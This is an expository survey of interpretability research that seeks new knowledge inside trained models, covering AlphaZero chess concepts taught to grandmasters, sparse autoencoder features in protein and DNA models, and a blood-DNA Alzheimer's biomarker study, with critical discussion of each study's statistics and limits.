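### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

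The team then discarded every candidate that could not be taught to another network. For each vector they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line beats a rejected line along that same vector. The student was an early version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes to reduce

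$$\text{loss}=\sum_{x\in X_{\text{train}}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\,\pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

where $\pi(x)$ is a network's list of move probabilities in position $x$, and KL measures how far apart two such lists are. Then they counted how often student and teacher chose the same move in prototypes the student had not seen.

Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to test whether any lesson from a much stronger player would help as much. They improved significantly less than the students trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Choosing students by the 20% rule eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

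For novelty, the team asked whether AlphaZero's games or human games gave better material for rebuilding a concept vector. From each collection they extracted a list of basis directions, $u_i^{A}$ for AlphaZero and $u_i^{H}$ for humans, and computed

$$\text{novelty}_k(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{H}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{A}\Big\rVert^2$$

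The first term is the error of the best reconstruction from $k$ human directions, and the second is the error with $k$ of AlphaZero's. If the errors are 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.1. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

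The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. The team had fitted the vectors to positions from AlphaZero's games, which probably makes them easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's directions than from human ones. The filter also accepts any positive margin, however small. The human directions come from grandmasters' games, so they leave out ideas that grandmasters know but avoid, perhaps because those ideas are too hard to execute under time pressure. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may closely resemble familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for a lasting advantage. They think the novelty can lie in where and how AlphaZero applies it.

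### A queen for a knight and a bishop

One of the puzzles begins at White's ninth move. The grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moves the same bishop two squares further along the diagonal, to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. White now has the position the grandmaster wanted, with the same player to move, except that Black's pawn has advanced one square.

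Black then castles, which moves the king behind its pawns on that side of the board. The players exchange pieces in the centre until a black bishop is attacking White's queen. White ignores the threat and captures a knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop that captured it. White has given up a queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, usually counted as six together. White still has the better position because the advanced pawn has left Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

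Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen, though they usually sacrifice it for an immediate gain. Here White gives up the queen and continues improving the position of the other pieces. The unfamiliar part is seeing at move nine that a small pawn move will make this possible.

The second published puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and, in one continuation, gives up a pawn in front of the white king five moves later. A grandmaster described the pawn advance as "not natural". The team summarizes the concept as using tactical opportunities to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by placing pieces better. They concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They also drew a graph of how the concept relates to ones that people have named, and found links to two familiar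 ones, controlling space and recapturing material.

So the concept still has no usable description. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts, and treats the grandmaster study as evidence that such concepts are alien but learnable. Schut and colleagues avoided the need for a description by teaching from examples, as chess coaches often do.

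### The grandmasters' scores

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player, with 13 in total. The study had three phases:

1. The player tried to solve four puzzles per concept without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The preprint allots two hours to the first phase, one hour to the second and two hours to the last. Two hours allows about ten minutes per puzzle for a set of 12. The team randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a total that seems to count the second-phase puzzles twice.

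| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The preprint reports the same results as percentages, with the four players improving from 0 to 42, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. The final 44 percent fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15, as does the 6-point gain that the journal version prints beside the fourth player's scores. If 16 is right, the percentages give a final total of 24 of 52. Either way, the players went from solving about a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

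The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 extra solutions over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error looks too small. With eight concepts up, three level and two down, the usual formula can't give a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, rather than the seven implied by the published figures. Treating every answer as independent gives a similar result, with a rise of 22 percentage points and a standard error of about 9.5. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the evidence is much weaker than it first appears.

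### What else could explain the improvement

The study had no control group, so we don't know how much the four players would have gained from an hour with AlphaZero's solutions to other difficult positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, but they argue that players at this level search for such moves anyway. That may be true, but the first grandmaster solved none of the first 12 puzzles, and even a world champion might consider strange moves more seriously after seeing a dozen answers that all defied normal principles.

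The experiment with student networks did include a comparison of this kind. Students trained on one concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. So the students seem to have learned something generally useful from the prototypes, as well as the particular concept. The same could be true for people, which makes the human study's result harder to interpret.

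The grandmasters also got different puzzles before and after training. Random allocation makes the two sets equally hard on average, but with four puzzles per concept in each set, one easy puzzle in the second can look like learning. The preprint describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, with examples whose solutions are 33.g4 and 18.a4. Both are White pawn moves, but they come at different stages of a game and on opposite sides of the board. Someone who sees only the moves would struggle to say what connects them, and the players had no labels. A failure like this could mean that the concept is too hard, that the examples are poor, or that the vector doesn't represent a single idea, and the study's results don't show which.

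An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is normally a good one, but other moves may be good too. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives an example from the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening in which experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. The network gave about 90% of its probability to one reply in two training runs, and more than 85% to the other in two other runs. Those figures are from the network alone, and the search might even them out. Still, some of what a player learns from AlphaZero could be a preference specific to one training run. This concern doesn't apply to some puzzles. In one, most players would continue attacking Black's king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, and the team reports that this is the only plan that keeps White's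 advantage.

The most important limitation for microscope AI is that the grandmasters saw only positions and AlphaZero's moves, which anyone can get by querying the program. The team used activations and concept vectors to choose what to teach, but never showed them to the players. The study therefore passes the test of finding the candidate inside the model, but leaves open how much the inspection added. The team had already picked out positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, which requires only the versions' move preferences. Perhaps the players would have learned just as much from an hour with those positions in no particular order.

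Another team could test whether positions chosen with concept vectors teach players more than equally difficult positions chosen without them. Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes they used with the grandmasters, so the team could give those to a larger group of strong players and give the other positions to a second group. Outsiders can't repeat the discovery step exactly because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. They call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

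### Later work on chess and Go networks

The closest follow-up is Poupart's, which applies the idea to Leela Chess Zero and needs no access to AlphaZero. Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of lines, one chosen and one rejected. It divides its features into a common group $c$, which should be the same for both lines, and a distinguishing group $d$, which should not be active for both at once. An extra penalty encourages the split:

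$$L_{\text{contrast}}=\lVert c^{+}-c^{-}\rVert_1+\lVert d^{+}\odot d^{-}\rVert_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so a distinguishing feature adds to the penalty only if it is active on both lines.

The features carried little information about which line was better. A probe that used the distinguishing features to tell chosen lines from rejected ones had an F1 score of 0.566, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. With all the features, it reached only 0.578. Poupart interpreted a few hand-picked features, including one that seemed to track the safety of pieces and another that seemed to track threats by rooks. Both ideas are familiar to club players, and the work did not include a study with people. The results suggest that directions which separate good plans from bad ones in general are hard to find, even when it is easy to find one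 that separates a single pair. They don't refute the AlphaZero result, since the program and the method both differ.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80 to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to between 50 and 65%, where 50% is chance. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations.

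A network that has to output a move can discard information about the centre once it has used it, so a low probe score shows that a human concept has faded but not that a machine concept has replaced it. There is better evidence for look-ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Jenner and colleagues found a computation in Leela that looks ahead to later moves. Human players also look ahead, but less well.

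Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Probes trained on ordinary chess became less accurate, with accuracy for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) falling from 84% to 72%. The Chess960 set had only 240 positions, but the drop suggests that a direction that appears to represent a concept may partly represent the kinds of position in which that concept usually occurs.

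In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) explained moves without using activations. They had language models write short programs that each check a board for one property. They kept a program if its property was more common in winning positions than in losing ones, as judged by Stockfish. To explain a good move, they selected properties that tend to hold after it but not after a weaker move. They then scored each property on positions not used in the selection, including near misses in which the player started well but then lost the advantage.

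With the language model Fable 5, this method scored 0.296 out of 1. Commentary based on 21 concept probes in Leela scored 0.051 with the same model, and asking the model directly for an explanation scored 0.031. The comparison is evidence against probes but weaker evidence about the search for new concepts, because someone had to define the 21 concepts before training probes for them. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations to the directly prompted ones in 60% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9%, includes an even split.

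Most of the properties were familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. A few were odder, including one that holds when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. A player can understand this property and check it on a board, which nobody can do with AlphaZero's concept vectors. Press and Golubev tested which explanations players preferred, not whether the players improved, so their results don't show whether the property would help a grandmaster.

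The same method works in Go, where Fable 5 scored 0.314 with it and 0.159 without. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Go players have already improved by studying the moves of superhuman programs. The most famous of those moves is the 37th in a 2016 game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's makers thought a human would choose it about once in 10,000 times. Schut and colleagues use it as their leading example of knowledge that only a machine has. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, nobody has yet worked out the general concept behind it.

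## Unnamed features in protein and genome models

Protein and genome models take in and produce long strings of letters that stand for amino acids or DNA bases. A grandmaster who disagrees with AlphaZero can study the position on a board, but nobody can tell by eye why one letter fits a place in these strings better than another. Biologists also don't know what most natural proteins do. A model that has learned from millions or billions of them could contain regularities that no person has noticed, which makes biology a promising place to look for machine-unique knowledge.

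### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, each written as a letter, and biologists call each position in the chain a residue. ESM-2, the model behind most of the work on protein features, learned from tens of millions of these chains. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes the training task. A program hides about 15% of the residues at random, and the model has to predict them from the rest. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, training reduces

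$$L=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid x_{\setminus M})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct amino acid $x_i$ when it has only the visible residues to go on. A correct amino acid that got a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that got 0.05 adds 3.0.

The training task doesn't include labels for shape or function, but both are useful for prediction. Two residues far apart in the chain may touch once the protein has folded, and when one changes during evolution, the other often has to change too. A model that tracks such pairs makes better predictions. Researchers can recover maps of touching residues from models trained this way.

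People can't ask the model for this knowledge in words, because its whole vocabulary is amino acids. It can return probabilities for the 20 amino acids at position 57, but not an explanation of them. One way around this is to combine protein and language models. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model trained to fold proteins and to describe their functions in terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. People can ask this model about a protein's function, but its answer can't include a function that the vocabulary has no term for.

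### Scoring features against a database

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. Each layer has 320 neurons, and each SAE had 10,240 features. To find out what the features represent, they compared every feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which expert curators mark the parts of proteins that bind a metal, cut another molecule and so on.

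The scoring had to allow for features that are much narrower than the concepts. One feature is active on just two residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of residues long. It was never active in the wrong place on the 45 examples in the test set, but an ordinary count would say that it found only 1.1% of the residues it should have. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision by residue and recall by domain:

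$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{active residues inside the concept}}{\text{all active residues}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{domains with an active residue}}{\text{all domains}}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

By this count, the recombinase feature has a recall of 1. A feature matched a concept if its $F_1$ was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins, which is a fairly generous standard. Suppose a feature is active on 50 residues, 40 of them inside the right kind of domain, and those 40 fall in 8 of the 20 such domains. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4, and its $F_1$ is 0.53, so it counts as a match even though it missed 12 of the 20 domains.

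In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, and the features covered up to 143 different concepts. When Simon and Zou scored the model's own neurons in the same way, they found at most 46 matches per layer, covering 15 concepts. (These are the preprint's figures. *From conservation scores to language models*, a later review, gives 2,309 features.)

Much of the gap between 46 and 2,548 arises because an SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. As a share of the units, matches rose from 14% to 25%. The wider range of concepts is more impressive, and so is the result of a control in which Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights before training the SAEs. Those SAEs were just as large, but none of their features matched the biological concepts. Hundreds did respond to single types of amino acid, which an SAE can pick up from the data even if the model has learned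 nothing.

A match is only a correlation, so Simon and Zou also tested whether the model uses some of its features. Collagen, a protein in tendons and skin, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three of the features were active on this pattern. When the researchers increased the activation of these features at a single glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. Features that responded to glycine in general had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the pattern, though biochemists have long known about it.

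### From a false alarm to a missing label

Some of a feature's apparent mistakes turned out to be errors in the database. Feature 939 is active on one residue in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. Simon and Zou found that all but one of the proteins where it was strongly active had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The scoring rule counted the exception, B2GFH1, as a false positive, but the residues around the active position closely resembled a Nudix box, and the protein's entry in InterPro, another database, listed the motif.

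The feature was right and Swiss-Prot was incomplete. ESM-2 had never received a Nudix label, so this shows that its internals can help people annotate proteins. However, biologists learned nothing new about B2GFH1. They had already recorded this information elsewhere, and the feature could be checked only because of that record.

Simon and Zou give two more examples. Feature 436 detected a peptidase S1 domain, part of a protein-cutting enzyme, that was missing from Swiss-Prot but recorded in other databases. Feature 9046 is active in a group of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Only one of these proteins has marked binding sites, and they lie right next to the residues where the feature is active. Simon and Zou used this protein to suggest where the others bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Those binding sites may not have been recorded anywhere, and Simon and Zou say that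 further work is needed to validate them.

### When a feature has no label

Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features overall. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou set up a pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, and ran it on 1,200 randomly chosen features:

1. Select about 40 proteins on which the feature's peak activation ranges from zero to very high.
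2. Give Claude the activations, the positions and amino acids involved, and what Swiss-Prot records about each protein. Claude writes a description of what seems to activate the feature.
3. Give Claude the description and the database records of different proteins, and have it predict how strongly the feature will be active on each.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The median correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The descriptions were about equally accurate for features that matched Swiss-Prot concepts well and features that matched them poorly.

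These are good results for a labelling tool, but they provide little evidence of new biology. Claude received the database records both when it wrote the descriptions and when it made the predictions. If a feature is active on proteins from one family, the family name alone could produce a high correlation. The pipeline describes features in existing vocabulary, so a feature for which no words exist would probably get a poor or misleading description. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, warns that a feature's interpretability is not the same as the quality of its description.

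A feature that matches no database annotation can still represent a known structure. In one of Simon and Zou's examples, feature 8386 matched no Swiss-Prot annotation, but Claude identified it as a hexapeptide beta helix. This is a known structure in which the chain winds in a regular coil, but Swiss-Prot doesn't mark it.

The databases leave out a great deal. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, curators had entered only about 350 short functional motifs in the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database by 2025. To address this, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, a follow-up by Silberg, Simon and Zou, compares features with more than 20 sources and checks whether the active regions have similar shapes. A feature that still has no label after these checks is a better candidate, though still unconfirmed.

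An unnamed feature could be an artefact of the SAE. Biohub, a nonprofit research institute that trains protein models, explains in *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* that a small SAE may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, where a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Someone who trains the larger SAE gets more features without learning more biology, and some of the new features may be subdivisions that no biologist would bother to name.

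Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mostly store patterns that evolution has preserved, and have learned little of the underlying physics. A feature that marks a real pattern of this kind can show a biologist that certain residues tend to occur together, but not what they are for, and the model may contain no information about that. Turning the pattern into a discovery takes evidence from outside the model, such as changing those residues in a real protein and measuring what happens, or solving the protein's structure.

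### Starting from a property

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), who called their tool InterProt, also applied SAEs to ESM-2, but started with measured properties such as how well a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it ends up. They trained a linear probe to predict each property from SAE features. The probe gives each feature a weight, so a researcher can look up the most heavily weighted features and see which residues they mark.

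Some of these features marked sequence patterns that biologists already knew to affect heat tolerance or location. Others also predicted heat tolerance or location but had no known function, and Adams and colleagues propose that they may be involved in unknown mechanisms. The method gives laboratories a short list of features to test, with a guess about what each one does, which is a clear advantage over picking unlabelled features at random.

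The guess may still be wrong. Adams and colleagues found that some ESM-2 features are active across many kinds of protein and many are active on only one family. If a family is common in bacteria that live in hot springs, a feature that is active only on that family will predict heat tolerance, even if the residues it marks do nothing to stabilise the protein.

Gujral, Berger and colleagues published a similar study in PNAS in 2025. According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they expanded a representation of 480 neurons into about 20,000 units. The units again stood most often for protein families, along with certain functions, including metabolic processes. Gujral told MIT News at the time that people might someday learn new biology by opening up the models, once the models are much more powerful.

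*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared a protein model's features with laboratory measurements. For each mutation that replaces one amino acid with another, the researchers counted the positions at which the mutation silenced a feature. The higher the count, the more function the protein had lost in experiments. The researchers had not used those experiments to choose the features, so the result is independent evidence that the features track something real. But they had already matched these features to known annotations, such as ATP binding sites, so the study did not test unnamed features.

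*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* offers new candidates for residues that stabilise nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Features associated with heat-resistant nanobodies marked residues already known to stabilise them, along with others that nobody had characterised. The study leaves it to later work to show that these other residues have a stabilising effect. Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that raising or suppressing certain features while a model generated enzymes led to higher activity, but that activity was only predicted.

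### What Evo 2's features recovered

Evo 2 is a DNA model trained to predict the next base in genomes from every domain of life. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with several partners, including the interpretability company Goodfire. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe the model in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, published in Nature in 2026.

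The team trained an SAE on one layer of the model, then looked for features that were more active on stretches of DNA with a known structure than on stretches without it. In bacteria, they found features for genes, the gaps between genes, and two kinds of RNA that help make proteins. In the human genome, they found features for exons (the parts of a gene that remain in its final RNA), introns (the parts that cells cut out) and the boundaries between them. Some features corresponded to coils and sheets in the protein that a gene encodes, although the model was trained only on DNA. Another became active just after mutations that scramble the rest of a gene or cut it short, and others resembled known binding sites for proteins that switch genes on and off.

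Biologists already had names for all of these features. A contrastive search could hardly have found anything else, because it needs examples of what it is searching for. The team came closest to new information when it applied the exon and intron features to the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. The features correctly identified the structure of its genes. This gives people familiar kinds of annotations for another genome. Smaller models yield familiar concepts too. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) also recovered binding sites involved in switching genes on and off.

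The most striking feature, number 19746, tracks prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It was also active on some regions that a standard detection program had not marked as viral but that contained genes typical of prophages, and on CRISPR spacers, the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. It stayed active when the team replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences. They took this as a sign that Evo 2 had learned to associate spacers with viruses and had not just memorised viral DNA. That is plausible, but a scrambled spacer contains no viral sequence, so a researcher using the feature to look for unknown viruses would need to know that it also responds to places where viral DNA would normally be.

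Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active in the prophages and almost nowhere else, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. They scored each method with the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Evo 2, feature 19746 | 0.636 |
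| Evo 2, classifier trained on its activations | 0.680 |
| geNomad, a standard detection program | about 0.79 |

The feature did well given that nobody had trained it to find prophages, but geNomad is the better tool for finding them. Lindsey and colleagues also found 305 regions outside the verified list that at least two models had flagged. They checked each by hand and classed 22 as likely viruses, which the reference data had probably missed. However, these regions were found by classifiers trained on labelled viral DNA, not by unnamed features.

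### Explaining variants in ClinVar

ClinVar is a public database of human genetic variants and their effects on health. The effects of many of these variants are unknown, which can leave a patient without a diagnosis for years. In *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, Goodfire reports work with the Mayo Clinic that uses Evo 2's activations to predict these effects.

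The team first trained a probe to tell disease-causing variants from harmless ones, using the difference between the model's activations on the normal sequence and on the altered one. On 839,000 variants that change a single base, the probe scored 0.997, meaning a randomly chosen harmful variant would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. It also scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it had not trained on.

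The simplest way to query Evo 2 about a variant is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the altered sequence and the normal one. When Brixi and colleagues did this for single-base variants in the protein-coding parts of genes, Evo 2 ranked fourth among the models compared. The probe beat the existing methods it was compared with, but it had the advantage of training on labelled variants. The two results therefore aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Evo 2's activations contain medically useful information that is hard to get from its output.

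For the explanations, the team trained more probes to detect known features of the genome, such as the sites where cells cut out introns. They measured how much each variant changed these probes' predictions, and a language model turned the list of changes into a paragraph. Another language model graded the explanations of 154 well-studied variants at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Explanations written from basic information about the variant, without the probes' results, averaged 2.8.

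Each of the 4.2 million variants in ClinVar now has a machine-written hypothesis, including about 2 million whose significance is uncertain. If even a small fraction of these hypotheses hold up, the work will help more people than everything else in this area. But Goodfire acknowledges that the probes can detect only mechanisms biologists already know, and that the hypotheses still need to be validated experimentally.

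### The ESM Atlas

In May 2026, Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a successor to ESM-2 trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. It also released the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins arranged by the similarity of their internal representations in ESMC. The SAE behind the Atlas has 16,384 features, and AI agents have written a description of every one. Because the agents work with existing biological terms, a complete set of descriptions doesn't show that biologists understand every feature.

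The Atlas works best on proteins that have similar parts but very different sequences. It places CRISPR enzymes near some uncharacterised proteins, which could turn out to be important, and near Fanzor, a gene editor found in fungi and other complex organisms. The link between Fanzor and CRISPR is less surprising, because biologists had already traced both to related bacterial proteins. Christine Orengo, a computational biologist at University College London, told Scientific American that the predictions could help uncover new functions but will need to be evaluated first.

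The closest thing to a laboratory confirmation is the case of TMEM65, a human protein linked to mitochondrial disease. In an interview for Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido of Biohub said that TMEM65 had no known function, that the Atlas showed its similarity to proteins that carry ions across membranes, and that experiments have since confirmed the connection. The experiments showed that TMEM65 exchanges sodium and calcium. If someone noticed the similarity in the Atlas before the experiments began, this is an excellent example of microscope AI. But Candido gives no dates, and the experiments may have been under way or finished before anyone looked. TMEM65 is also only one example from a map of billions, and it's hard to judge how much weight to give one success without knowing how often such similarities are misleading.

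In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the features to sort 974 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. The features alone got 78.9% right, slightly less than the 80.5% from BLASTp, a decades-old program that looks for similar sequences. Adding information about how strongly each feature was active raised the figure to 85.6%. BLASTp found no similar sequence for 123 of the enzymes, and for 62% of those, the correct class was among the top five predicted from the features.

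The harder test left a whole class of enzymes out of training, then used the features to predict which of seven broad types of reaction its members carry out. The predictions were right 47.7% of the time, against 14.3% for random guessing. So the features contain some information about enzymes unlike any in the training set, but predictions for such enzymes would still be wrong more often than right.

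Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly characterised proteins that might be enzymes. The list comes from a keyword search of the domain names already attached to these proteins, not from the features. None of the candidates has been tested in a laboratory.

### A negative result from cell models

Another family of models is trained on measurements of each gene's activity in millions of individual cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) covers two of them, Geneformer and scGPT. Between 29% and 59% of their SAE features matched known biology, a higher share than InterPLM found in ESM-2, although the two studies used different standards for a match. Many features corresponded to groups of genes that work together.

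Biologists would most like to learn which genes control which others. The study looked for this information by comparing the features with the effects of disturbing particular genes. Only 6.2% of the responses were specific in the way that real knowledge of gene control would produce. A control with several tissues gave no evidence that the choice of cells was responsible, and the study concludes that the models lack the information. The models have learned which genes tend to be active together. This can happen because one gene controls the other or because a third controls both, and a model can predict the data well without distinguishing these cases.

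This supports Posner and colleagues' warning that inspection cannot recover a mechanism that training never pushed the model to learn. A better SAE would not help, and the study recommends training on data from experiments that disturb genes. The result is also useful to biologists because it shows that they should not treat features from these models as a map of gene control.

### Three outcomes

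Reports on these models tend to conflate finding a known concept again, filling a gap in a database, and learning something that no biologist knew. These results differ greatly in value, and the examples are very unevenly distributed among them.

| Outcome | Examples from unlabelled features |
|---|---|
| Known concept found again | Up to 143 concepts in a layer of ESM-2, about a dozen kinds of structure in Evo 2, and many more in other models |
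| Gap in a database filled | Two confirmed from other databases (the Nudix box and the peptidase S1 domain), and one set of binding sites proposed but not confirmed |
| New biology | None confirmed in the laboratory; TMEM65 is a possible case if the prediction came first |

The first row is large partly because known concepts are what researchers can check, so its size doesn't prove that the models contain nothing else. Most features in most of these models still have no label, even in recent work. In *RumiFold*, for example, 13.7% of the features matched an annotation, compared with 1.1% for an untrained SAE, and most of the matches were again families or domains. Some of the remaining 86% may well reflect biology that nobody has described, but the slow and expensive step of picking one and testing it is still missing.

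Money and laboratory time have gone to testing the models' outputs instead. When Biohub tested proteins that its system had designed to bind to five disease-related targets, between 36% and 88% of the smaller designs worked. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of Evo 2's first year, reports that 16 of 285 viruses designed with the model could multiply and attack the intended bacteria. Both achievements came from querying the models. Laboratories probably test designs first because a designed protein is valuable as soon as it works, whereas a confirmed feature gives a biologist one more fact.

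Goodfire's own account is consistent with the empty third row. Its page about its life sciences work, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, lists the Evo 2 project but describes a different project's result as the first major natural-science finding from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That project studied a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood.

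## The Alzheimer's signal found in a blood-DNA model

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) reports that a model called Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease mostly from the lengths of DNA fragments in a person's blood. Goodfire wrote the paper with Prima Mente, the company that built Pleiades and hopes to diagnose brain diseases with it. A biomarker is anything measurable in the body that indicates a disease. Many laboratories can already measure these lengths, so people could use the finding straight away, unlike the AlphaZero concepts and most protein features. It is less clear whether the finding is new and whether it is true.

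### What DNA in the blood can reveal

When a cell dies, its DNA breaks up and some of the pieces, called cell-free DNA, end up in the blood. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the half-life of these pieces at 15 to 30 minutes, so a blood sample reflects cells that died very recently.

The pieces have characteristic lengths because of how cells store DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around clusters of protein, like thread around a row of spools. Each cluster with its DNA is called a nucleosome. Enzymes cut the exposed DNA between nucleosomes more easily than the wound DNA. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 base pairs (the units of DNA length) wrap around each cluster, and a linker protein protects about 20 more. The most common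 fragment in blood is therefore about 167 base pairs long. Fragments from tumours tend to be shorter.

Cell-free DNA also carries methylation, small chemical tags attached to some of the Cs in the sequence. The tags don't change the letters, but they affect which genes a cell uses. Neurons and white blood cells have different patterns of tags, so a fragment's tags give a clue to the kind of cell it came from. The two kinds of information overlap somewhat because fragments with little methylation are generally shorter, as Liu and colleagues note.

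### Pleiades and the classifier built on it

*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) presents the model in three sizes, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, where each token is a DNA letter or a mark for a methyl tag. The model first learned to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences, and neither task involves a diagnosis.

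Prima Mente trained a classifier on the model's internal representations to detect Alzheimer's. The data came from an Oxford University study of 81 people. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the controls were similar to them in age and sex. The participants' blood yielded more than 30 billion DNA fragments, and the team kept only those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease.

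Pleiades turns each fragment into an embedding, a list of activations that summarises it. The classifier merges the embeddings from each region into one, then merges those into a single embedding for the person and predicts from that. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports an 89% success rate for early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when Prima Mente added protein markers from existing blood tests. A single success rate doesn't show how many of the errors were missed patients and how many were false alarms, so it's difficult to compare with other results.

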